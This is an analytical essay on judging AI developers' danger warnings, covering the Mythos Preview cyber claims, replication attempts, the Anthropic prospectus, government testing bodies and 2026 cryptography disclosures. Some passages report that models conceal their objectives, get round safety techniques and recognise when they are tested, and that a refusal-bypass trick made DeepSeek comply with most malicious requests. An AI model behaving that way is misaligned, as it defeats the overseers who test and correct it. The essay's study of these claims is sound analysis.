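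The heads of America's largest banks reportedly met the Treasury Secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve that week to discuss the model. Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering six months earlier, now said that the world had "no choice but to take the cyber threat associated with Mythos seriously", though he added that the company had "a history of scare tactics". His concession is stronger evidence than praise from a partner would be, because it went against his earlier position. However, an official who dismissed the threat would also have risked blame for any attack that followed.

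### The sceptics

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that Anthropic had published neither a comparison with existing security tools nor a false-positive rate, the share of reported flaws that are not real. AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin* quotes her as saying that withholding the model suited the company's image of putting safety first but "simply obscures experts' abilities to independently validate their claims". It also quotes Henry Ajder, an adviser on AI, who disagreed: "I don't see this as security theatre."

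Khlaaf's objection was a good one. A scanner that flags everything will find every flaw, but it will also produce more reports than the software's maintainers can handle. The technical account said that the team had met no false positives in FFmpeg, where a separate program can confirm a crash, but it gave no false-positive rate for the thousands of other findings.

LeCun, who had by then left Meta, was blunter, responding to a post by AISLE with "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion", according to Telecom Live's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*. Self-delusion is a different charge from dishonesty, and it is fair to consider because a company can sincerely believe a story that suits it.

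In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist and author Cal Newport made the fullest case for doubting Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview. He pointed out that the ability to find and exploit software flaws was not new. Researchers had used GPT-4 to exploit known flaws in 2024, and Anthropic had said that its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, found over 500 zero-days. On a well-known test of hacking skill, Opus 4.6 had scored 66.6 per cent and Mythos Preview 83.1 per cent, which Newport called solid incremental progress. He also noted that one celebrated attack on the Firefox browser worked only with some common protections switched off. He concluded that readers should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until someone independent has checked them.

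Newport was right that no new skill appeared suddenly, and he was right about Firefox. The benchmark supports him less than it seems to, because a rise from 66.6 to 83.1 per cent removes about half of the failures. He also omitted the result that best supported Anthropic, which was that Mythos Preview far outperformed Opus 4.6 at turning Firefox flaws into working exploits, although that test lacked the same protections.

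### Could smaller models find the same flaws?

Sceptics relied heavily on an experiment by AISLE, which Fort described in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He gave eight small, cheap models, most of them with open weights, the code containing two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. All eight spotted the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, but only one recovered the full reasoning behind the subtler flaw in OpenBSD. Fort, whose company had been finding such flaws since 2025, did not doubt Anthropic's results. He argued that the system around a model matters more than the model, and that claims of a single restricted model changing everything were overstated.

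Fort gave the models a lot of help by showing them the right section of code and, in the OpenBSD prompt, hinting at what to look for. After publication, a reader pointed out that one of the models still reported the FreeBSD flaw after programmers had fixed it. Fort then tested six models three times each on the repaired code and published the results. In 12 of the 18 runs, the models reported a flaw that was no longer there.

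Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) removed much of that help. The company, which also sells code-scanning software, gave five publicly available models the whole file containing each flaw and let them try eight times. None gave a fully correct account of either flaw. When given only the relevant function, the leading closed models did much better, and two explained the FreeBSD flaw's mechanism in all eight attempts.

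Eight attempts are too few to show that a model cannot find something. A model with a 2 per cent chance of finding the flaw on each try would fail all eight times about 85 per cent of the time. Anthropic had made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, spread over many files, for under $20,000 in total. A patient attacker with a weaker model could also make many runs.

Later attempts with better software around the models went further. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that small models scanning a whole codebase repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw, but it does not claim the same for OpenBSD. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* describes progress on several of the flaws with GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (August 2026) reports reproducing such findings with commercial models and the researcher's own open-source system.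 These experiments are strong evidence that good engineers could already find many of the same flaws without Mythos Preview. However, they started from flaws that Anthropic had made public, and a flaw is easier to look for once you know it exists.

Anthropic's main reply was that it had worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine those into complete attacks, rather than its ability to find flaws (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*). The April account had already stressed exploits, so the company did not invent this explanation after the criticism. Fort had conceded much the same point. His models could discuss how to exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but none devised the method that Mythos Preview had used to get round a practical obstacle, and he did not test whether their own ideas worked.

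The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, by a former penetration tester (someone companies pay to attack their systems), compares the models on ExploitBench, which tests their ability to build exploits for the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Mythos Preview achieved the most severe result on 16 to 18 of 41 flaws, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so on one or two. Anthropic supported the test's development, so the results are not wholly independent evidence. The essay also reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier, who cited an experiment by AISLE when calling Mythos hype, appears to advise AISLE, according to a LinkedIn page.

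### What the following months showed

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview within days of its announcement and called it "a step up over previous frontier models", though it said the field was already improving rapidly. This supported Anthropic against the claim that nothing had changed. But by 30 April, 23 days after the announcement, anyone could use GPT-5.5, which AISI had found comparable, as Willison (2026) noted.

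On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. According to the unofficial site mythos.one, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public 18 days later, on 9 June, with a safeguard that passed high-risk requests to a weaker model, and released Mythos 5 to trusted partners with fewer restrictions. Anthropic tested the new cyber safeguards and found them extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. It is more plausible that the safeguards were nearly ready when the company wrote the May statement than that they improved a great deal in 18 days. The general release of GPT-5.5 had also weakened the case for waiting.

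Partners' results varied widely. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a program that transfers data in billions of devices, received five findings, of which three were false alarms, one was a harmless bug and one was a real but minor vulnerability. He called the episode "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". The two results are compatible, because curl is unusually well audited and does far less than a browser. But Anthropic chose which partners' successes to publicise, and it had no reason to publicise curl's result.

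The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) also gave the missing false-positive rate. Three sets of figures show how well the claims held up as more people checked them.

| Published | What people checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April | 198 reports, reviewed by contractors for Anthropic | Exact agreement with the model's severity rating in 89% |
| May | 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical, reviewed mostly by six outside firms | 90.6% real; 62.4% confirmed as high or critical |
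| September | Findings rated by both the model and the software's maintainers | Model rated 91.5% high or critical; maintainers rated 51.3% so |

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the claim of thousands of severe flaws rested on just 198 reviews. A random sample of 198 would be large enough, with a margin of error of about four points either way. But this sample was not random, because Anthropic sent its most severe findings for review first, and the severity ratings looked less reliable as more findings were checked. The claim of thousands still held up. In May the model had reported 6,202 high or critical flaws in open-source projects, and about 3,000 of them would still count as serious if the checked findings were typical and the maintainers' stricter ratings applied throughout.

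The September figures come from Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, a check of the public ledger by an employee of VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws. Of 26,153 findings, only 2,736 had reached the ledger, which listed 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. Garrity doubts Anthropic's claim that about 91 per cent of its findings are real, because withdrawals outnumber fixes. But maintainers can reject a report faster than they can fix a flaw, and 2,096 reports were still waiting for a fix. Withdrawals made up 9 per cent of the ledger, which is consistent with Anthropic's figure so far but will not be if maintainers reject many more. Garrity's stronger objection is that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched findings, more than twice the ledger's number, and that its separate lists of public advisories did not match either.

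Schneier had already called the data "fishy" in June. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objected that the company was asking people to trust it without details, and wrote that the supposed superiority of Mythos at finding flaws was "just not true". He was right to object to the secrecy, but the lack of published data did not show that Mythos was no better than other models. Some published results supported his claim. In Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos*, from August, Mythos came 15th of 17 at finding one class of flaw, in which a website lets one user access another's records. However, Semgrep had graded Mythos by a different method from the rest, and that kind of flaw has little to do with breaking into an operating system.

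The severe fallout described in the warning did not occur in the first months. Britain's count of serious incidents was steady in the spring, after GPT-5.5 became public, and officials did not report a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks until November. OpenAI's safeguards and the partners' repairs may have helped, so the steady count does not refute the warning, but it is evidence against the idea that publicly releasing any model at that level would cause immediate disaster.

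### How far a warning should move a listener

A developer's commercial motives do not make its warnings false, but they affect how likely it would be to issue the same warnings if the danger were not real. The more likely that is, the less a listener learns from hearing them.

Suppose that companies consider 1,000 claims that a new model is seriously dangerous, and that 200 of them (20 per cent) are true. One company is fairly careful. It warns in 90 per cent of the true cases and 30 per cent of the false ones. Another is just as alert to real danger but likes publicity, and warns in 80 per cent of the false cases. An outside tester then checks every claim that led to a warning. The test is right in 80 per cent of true cases and wrongly positive in 10 per cent of false ones. (All the figures are invented.)

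| | Careful company | Eager company |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about real dangers | 180 | 180 |
| Warnings about false ones | 240 | 640 |
| Chance that a warning is true | 43% | 22% |
| Real dangers that the test confirms | 144 | 144 |
| False ones that the test wrongly confirms | 24 | 64 |
| Chance after a warning and a positive test | 86% | 69% |

The chance that the danger is real starts at 20 per cent. A warning from the careful company more than doubles it, while one from the eager company barely changes it. A positive outside test without any warning would raise the chance to 67 per cent, and the eager company's warning would add only two or three points to that. Newport's advice to discount companies' claims almost entirely is therefore right for the eager company but too harsh for the careful one.

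The same arithmetic explains why an admission that a company would rather not make is so persuasive. A company that hates to alarm anyone might warn in only 40 per cent of cases where the risk is real and 2 per cent of cases where it is not. Its warning would raise the probability that the risk is real from 20 to 83 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the warning and the test are separate pieces of evidence. People can easily count the same evidence twice, as Newport's essay did when it listed a statement by Clem Delangue of Hugging Face and an experiment by Fort as two findings against Anthropic. A reader pointed out that Delangue was describing Fort's experiment. In the example, a negative test would lower the careful company's 43 per cent to 14. Someone who heard about that test from two people and counted it twice would end up at 4 per cent.

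Nobody knows how often any developer's warnings are false, but a developer's past behaviour gives some indication. A month before it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. It also rated the biological risk from Mythos Preview as low. A company that raises the alarm at every opportunity would have done neither. This suggests that Anthropic is more careful on technical questions than its critics say.

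### Four tests of a warning

Four questions help estimate how likely a developer would be to give the same warning if it were untrue: whether the developer loses anything by giving it, whether events could prove it wrong, whether outsiders can check it, and whether the developer's earlier forecasts came true.

Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales. That is a real cost, but a company with a mediocre model would have lost less by doing the same, so withholding is a poor way to tell a dangerous model from an ordinary one. Anthropic may also have lost less than it seemed, since Mythos Preview was expensive to run and the company's later share prospectus lists a shortage of computing power as a risk. Giving the model to some fifty organisations was a better signal, because they could check for themselves whether it worked and several of them compete with Anthropic. But they were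 not neutral, since Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA had all agreed to invest in the company.

A reputation for danger can also hurt a developer. In June Anthropic had to send senior technical staff to Washington to argue against an export control, according to Fortune (2026), and the Defense Department was publicly celebrating its move to other suppliers. If Anthropic had hoped its warnings would win over the government, they had not done so by then.

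Anthropic's claims about software were specific enough to be proved wrong. It named programs, gave numbers and used hashes to commit itself to details it would publish later. But no outcome would contradict the statement that the fallout "could be severe". A better version would have predicted, for example, how many additional serious intrusions would follow within a year of an unrestricted release.

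Outsiders could check part of the company's case immediately. On the day of the announcement, Willison found OpenBSD's patch from 25 March and traced the surrounding code back 27 years. The British institute had its own access to the model, and maintainers could judge the reports they received. But independent researchers such as Khlaaf could not run the model, and five months later the company's own counts were still inconsistent.

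The company's forecasts have a mixed record. In April it correctly predicted that rivals would soon have similar abilities, and they had them within weeks. But in March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months, which did not happen across the industry in that time. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. By September 2027 people will be able to tell whether such a system exists.

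Most of the evidence supports Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was a real advance, especially at building exploits. Its claim that few others could do similar work was weaker from the start and out of date within a month. Its prediction of severe harm depended on attackers and defenders as well as on the model, so the company's knowledge of its own product gives it much less authority on that question.

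### The prospectus

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its share offering, which described the company and its risks to investors. It sold about $81 billion of shares in November, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The warnings in the prospectus were stronger than anything in the April announcement. The company wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It also wrote that the damage from one incident might exceed what the entire insurance industry could cover, that attackers had already used AI in high-profile cyberattacks, and that misuse in biology could do even greater harm.

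Statements in a prospectus carry legal liability. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue over a false statement or an important omission without proving that the company meant to deceive them. But a company risks much more by leaving out a danger than by listing one that never arrives, so its lawyers will include almost anything. This makes a listed danger weaker evidence than the liability suggests. If the lawyers would list 99 per cent of real dangers and 90 per cent of imaginary ones, finding a danger on the list would raise the probability that it is real from 20 per cent to only about 22.

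The length of the warnings is not much of a guide either. They fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of them, against 15,600 in Meta's filing. Quantinuum, a quantum computer maker that few people consider a threat to civilisation, has the second-highest count, at 50,400.

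Anthropic's statements about the present deserve more weight than its list of possible disasters, because they do little to sell shares and the company could be sued if they were false. It told investors that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their behaviour might decline as a result. It also said that the models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its safety research. These admissions concern a loss of control over the models more than their misuse by criminals or states.

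The warnings about catastrophe do less well on the other tests. The ones Nolan quotes give no dates or probabilities, so an investor could not tell in five years whether they had been wrong. They do match what Anthropic had been saying in public for years, so the company was not frightening officials while reassuring its shareholders. But safety is also part of its pitch to investors. In a letter to prospective shareholders, the founders said they had started the company largely to help the world gain the benefits of AI and "avoid its dangers".

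A prospectus also has a narrower purpose than a government's risk assessment. Anthropic had to tell investors what might reduce the value of their shares, so an attack on a hospital matters in the document mainly because it could lead to lawsuits, regulation and damage to the company's reputation. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that it contains little about the risks to everyone else and proposes a second prospectus, written for the public.

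## Independent tests and secret evidence

A warning is more credible when someone outside the developer has tested the model. But testing a model before release usually requires the developer's permission, and the testers often cannot publish everything they learn. In December 2026 the US government and two developers announced a danger to some of the encryption that protects the internet, but did not tell the public exactly what it was.

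### Who can test an unreleased model

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran many of the cyber tests, is part of the science ministry. It is not a regulator and cannot demand models, so developers share them voluntarily, sometimes with the safeguards disabled. AISI publishes many of its results, and it also published an account of its own accident in July 2026, when its agents acted against real organisations. Its main weakness is that a developer that disliked a report could share less next time, although nobody has shown that this concern has softened AISI's findings.

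The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. CAISI oversees TRAINS, a testing group whose members include the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects government communications. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a May 2026 article, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to supply models with few or no guardrails, and Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted similar terms in 2024. The tests cover cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons.

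Unlike private testers, TRAINS can compare a model's answers with classified knowledge through the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. But the government has not disclosed the terms of its agreements or the group's benchmarks, so outsiders cannot tell what happens when a model does badly.

In *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino point out that CAISI has no statutory authority and ask Congress to give it at least $84 million a year. They also think its agreements cover only models that companies intend to release. This would be a serious gap, because developers use their strongest models internally first. The encryption weaknesses of 2026 came from unreleased models.

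Private evaluators began to fill this gap in late 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) described agreements with METR and three other organisations.

| Tester | What it can see | What it can publish | Whose consent it needs |
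|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models that developers share, some without safeguards | Its own reports | The developer's |
| CAISI and TRAINS | Models with few or no guardrails, and classified knowledge to compare them with | Selected evaluations | The developer's |
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what an employee sees | Reports that Anthropic cannot veto but can redact narrowly | Anthropic's |
| Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce at OpenAI | Whatever falls within an agreed scope | Independent reports, though OpenAI can redact confidential material and request delays | OpenAI's |

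Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Their access is comparable, but METR has it by invitation rather than by law, as bank examiners do. Companies also have real secrets to protect, but a reader cannot tell whether a redacted passage held a trade secret or an embarrassing result. An evaluator can reduce this problem by stating whether the redacted passages would change its conclusions.

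An honest, independent tester can still report a misleading result if the test is flawed. Rosen and Covino note that models increasingly show signs of recognising when someone is testing them, and that existing methods cannot adequately measure how well safeguards work.

### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, gave the NSA the central role in American testing. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Agencies also had 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry could coordinate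 how they find software flaws and distribute fixes.

All these duties fall on the government. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, give officials access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and work with them to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. The lobbying firm BGR reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that a draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days of access, and that some in the industry wanted 14.

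The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls the framework "voluntary in form" but notes how much machinery it creates. Developers may not feel free to refuse, because they had seen the Defense Department blacklist Anthropic that spring and many want government contracts. The order also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court, so a developer could not rely on it to stop a review that ran past 30 days.

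The testing process covers only cyber abilities, so a model dangerous only in biology would not qualify. Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but they do not have to publish any. The NSA could therefore reach a well-founded judgement about a model without the public hearing of it.

This may already have happened. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios article of 6 December, VandeHei (2026) wrote that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He cited no source, named or unnamed, and did not identify the models or explain what rejection involved. The LessWrong user interstice (2026), who reposted the article, presented the statement as a claim about the NSA, but VandeHei's wording refers only to the administration.

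In the spring of 2026 the White House said it opposed Anthropic's plan to give Claude Mythos Preview to another 70 organisations. This is the one case on record of the White House trying to limit a model's distribution. It makes the Axios claim more plausible, but objecting publicly to wider access is much milder than secretly rejecting a model.

### When the proof would help an attacker

The surest way to prove that an attack works is to publish the method, but that also gives it to attackers. If the discoverer publishes only a summary, readers have to trust whoever wrote it. The details of a flaw in one program can be published once users have installed a fix. A weakness in widely used cryptography may have to stay secret for years while the cryptography is replaced, and a dangerous biological method may never be safe to publish.

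Cryptographers have faced this problem before. In the 1970s IBM, with the NSA's involvement, designed DES, a cipher that became a US government standard. Neither would explain certain design choices, and many outsiders suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the cipher. Around 1990 academics discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers and found that DES resisted it surprisingly well. IBM then revealed that its designers had known of the attack since 1974 and had kept quiet, after talks with the NSA, because explaining the design would have revealed the method.

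The secret part of the design had made DES stronger. But the NSA had also persuaded IBM that a shorter key was enough, and the short key eventually made the cipher breakable. The key length was public, so outsiders could criticise it from the start. They took about 15 years to learn that they had been wrong about the secret part of the design.

### What Anthropic published about encryption

Secure connections on the internet usually begin with public-key cryptography, which lets two computers that have never communicated before agree on a secret key. Its security depends on mathematical problems that, as far as is known, nobody can solve quickly. A large quantum computer would break the older systems, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, so NIST has approved "post-quantum" replacements, including ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Both are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds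 of dimensions.

Anthropic's earlier *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers had found using Mythos Preview, one on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and the other on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. Neither attack affected any system in use. The cryptography blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that outsiders could check the HAWK attack very easily, because anyone could run the code and it broke a weaker version of the scheme in a few hours. The AES result was harder to check because, although a computer can verify a proof, people still have to judge whether the proved statement means what it appears to mean.

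On 16 November Anthropic privately sent several cryptographers new results about lattices, which it published two weeks later. On the day of publication, the experts' panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, released *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), which found that the new attack "falls far short of compromising the current NIST standards". Against those standards, the attack needs a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already impractical. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, reached the same conclusion for the security firm Trail of Bits.

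The result still matters because of how the number of steps in the attack grows. Suppose that breaking a system whose parts have size n takes 2^n steps. Doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the number of steps from 2^256 to 2^512. The new attack is quasi-polynomial, which in simplified form means it takes about n^(log n) steps. The same doubling raises that number only from 2^64 to 2^81, so making the parts larger adds much less protection than cryptographers had believed.

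The simplified formula leaves out factors that make the actual amount of computation enormous. The panel estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. NIST's standards also keep n at 256 and gain strength by using more parts, and the attack works poorly against that design. The panel expects the attack to improve, but it does not know whether the improvements will reduce the computation needed to break real systems. It recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, since the older systems would be far easier for a quantum computer to break.

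### What the companies held back

Rumours were already circulating that AI companies had found something worse. On 28 November, *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) gave a reason to suspect that the companies were not hiding any such breakthrough, but this guess was proved wrong a week later.

On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to switch to post-quantum cryptography faster. It said that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (notice reproduced in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Eight technology companies then urged everyone to switch as soon as possible, and British officials confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery.

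Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave slightly more detail in a joint statement on 5 December. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some current cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also said they would finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. This change is better evidence of concern than the statement's wording because it is expensive.

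The official descriptions seemed to conflict. The NSA described a "significant threat" in its notice, but three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

Both claims can be true. The NSA was considering the discoveries together with the older worry about quantum computers, and it warned that adversaries were already storing encrypted data to read later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a test for this danger that adds the years data must stay secret to the years needed to replace the encryption, and compares the total with the years until someone can break it. If records must stay secret for ten years, replacement takes five and the break comes in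 twelve, records encrypted the old way during the last three years of the replacement will become readable while they still need to be secret.

The vagueness itself did harm. The companies did not say whether elliptic curves, which Bitcoin relies on, were affected. Bitcoin's price fell by more than 20 per cent, according to *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research as it mulls* (Wheatley, 2026). Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed. He was more specific than the official statements, advising people about "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve".

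The public had almost no details of the weaknesses that affected current systems, although it had full details of the lattice attack, which threatened nothing in use. The many endorsements of the warning should not count as separate evidence, because Cloudflare and perhaps others were relying on briefings. The best support for the warning is that two rival companies reported finding weaknesses independently.

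### The reported request to stop

On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. The newspaper cited people familiar with the matter, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Reuters then reported that the NSA was considering wider restrictions, under which researchers would need security clearances for sensitive work, commercial models would be less able to help users find weaknesses, and the NSA would see significant discoveries first.

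The NSA responded on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", but was protecting the companies from foreign spies (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms to defend against*, 2026). It did not say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026). An agency could ask two companies to stop one line of research and still truthfully say it was not slowing technology in general.

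| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's lattice attack does not break NIST's standards | Published papers, and named experts and organisations that examined them |
| Two companies found weaknesses in cryptography now in use | Both companies, with confirmation from US and British officials; no public details |
| The NSA asked for a pause | Unnamed people; the NSA has not answered directly |
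| Anthropic, Google and OpenAI paused | News reports relying on unnamed people; Axios was unsure whether all did |
| The NSA is considering clearances and a first look at discoveries | Two unnamed people, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) |
| The companies could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power | Axios, without a named source |
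| Officials rejected or pulled back several models | Axios, without any stated source |

Accounts of the pause differ on its timing. Wheatley writes that Anthropic stopped in October and the others in November, but he also writes that the order came about a week before his article of 6 December, which is too late to explain why Anthropic stopped. Several news organisations reported a request, so there probably was one, but it is unclear when it was made, what it said and how binding it was.

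The companies' own statement doesn't mention a pause, but it says they are adding safeguards to both their internal and commercial models to prevent the models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. That is a documented limit on research, whether or not the NSA requested it.

### Slower research or slower publication

Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for her work on the foundations of cryptography. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, published on 4 December, Goldwasser (2026) supported holding back discoveries that threaten systems in use while experts assess them and prepare repairs, but opposed slowing the search for such discoveries. She argued that people trust a cipher only after many experts have tried and failed to break it, and that mathematical knowledge will not remain confined to one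 country or a handful of companies.

The companies quoted her approvingly in their statement. The article discloses that she has an interest in the matter as a co-founder of Duality Technologies, which sells software for computing on encrypted data. Such software usually relies on lattices, so her company gains if people stay calm about Anthropic's lattice papers. Her point about research does not depend on that interest, and the two companies' separate discoveries support it, since a third team could presumably find the same weaknesses.

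The best argument for a pause is that a method can't be stolen before it is discovered. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the companies' work, according to VandeHei. Whether a pause helps therefore depends on how a rival would most likely get the method. A pause gives defenders time if the rival could get it only by theft, but deprives them of warning if the rival would soon find it independently. Chinese models are only months behind on several measures, which supports Goldwasser's view, though a rival would also need to look in the right place and spend enough on computing.

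The reported clearance rule looks harder to defend than a short pause. Experts told Reuters that the rule would shut many of the companies' foreign researchers out of their own work and would not bind laboratories abroad. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," said Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that both large companies and independent experts expected such controls to harm national security.

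### Checking a claim without the details

Delayed publication is the most familiar of several ways to give the public more than a bare summary. People who find a software flaw commonly give its maker about 90 days to fix it before they publish. A fixed date also requires them to show their evidence eventually. Anthropic made a similar commitment in April, when it published hashes of its unreleased reports on software flaws. The December statement contains neither hashes nor a publication date, although a hash would have revealed nothing about the weaknesses.

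Expert panels can work faster. The lattice panel reached a clear verdict within two weeks, and a similar group could examine the withheld weaknesses in confidence and publish only its conclusions. But Anthropic chose whom to consult about the lattice papers, and the experts could judge only what it showed them. The panel also asked AI companies to say what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent. This would be very useful, but if a company lists the systems it attacked and names the ones that resisted, readers can work out which ones did not.

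Sometimes a discoverer can demonstrate an ability without revealing the method. RSA encryption, for example, depends on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make a very large one. A company that could find them with little computing could publish the factors of a number nobody else had factored, and anyone could check the answer by multiplying. The companies may not be able to do this for numbers as large as those RSA uses in practice, since Axios reported that they had not actually broken encryption. Success on a smaller number would be less convincing unless they also showed how much computing it took, because existing methods can factor smaller numbers with enough ordinary computing.

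Goldwasser also helped invent a more general technique in the 1980s, the zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone convince others that a statement is true without showing them why. In principle, a company could use one to prove that it had a faster attack on a named system while keeping the attack secret. The proof would still reveal which system was weak.

Biology has no equivalent. Others can repeat a trial that uses harmless stand-ins, as Active Site's did, but such a trial gives only indirect evidence about weapons. Classified review may be the only way for anyone to examine the full evidence on the most dangerous questions, but it leaves the decision to officials, whose own interests then matter as much as the company's.

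### Governments as judges

The NSA protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, so a new way to break encryption threatens the first job and helps with the second. Soghoian told Reuters that one never knows "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". The WannaCry worm, which disrupted British hospitals in 2017, spread using an attack tool that Microsoft said had been stolen from the NSA. In December 2026 the agency urged people to replace the weak systems. That advice would make any secret attack less useful to the agency, so it is good evidence that its defensive side prevailed in that case. A rule giving the agency the first look at every discovery would let it decide privately next time whether to warn people or keep the attack for itself.

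Governments are also customers of the companies whose models they assess. The White House cited national security when it opposed wider access to Mythos Preview, but it also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both existing users and the government. Britain signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 to explore using their products in public services, while AISI was testing their models.

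CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models raise the question most directly. The administration renamed the centre in 2025 and told it to help secure American dominance of international AI standards. In *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, from September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models were less capable and much less secure than the best American ones. When testers used a common trick for getting round refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, and the American models with 8 per cent. CAISI also counted how often the models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's claims. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

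Eric Hartford, an open-model developer, replied in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025) that CAISI's evaluation was politics presented as science, and that it had found no hidden spyware or back door. He was right about the presentation, and nobody was counting how often American models repeated Washington's claims. But CAISI had not alleged a back door, so the lack of one does not refute its measurements. The gap in refusals matters to a business building a product on DeepSeek, but it shows much less about the danger from determined attackers, who can retrain any open-weight model, including an American one, to stop refusing.

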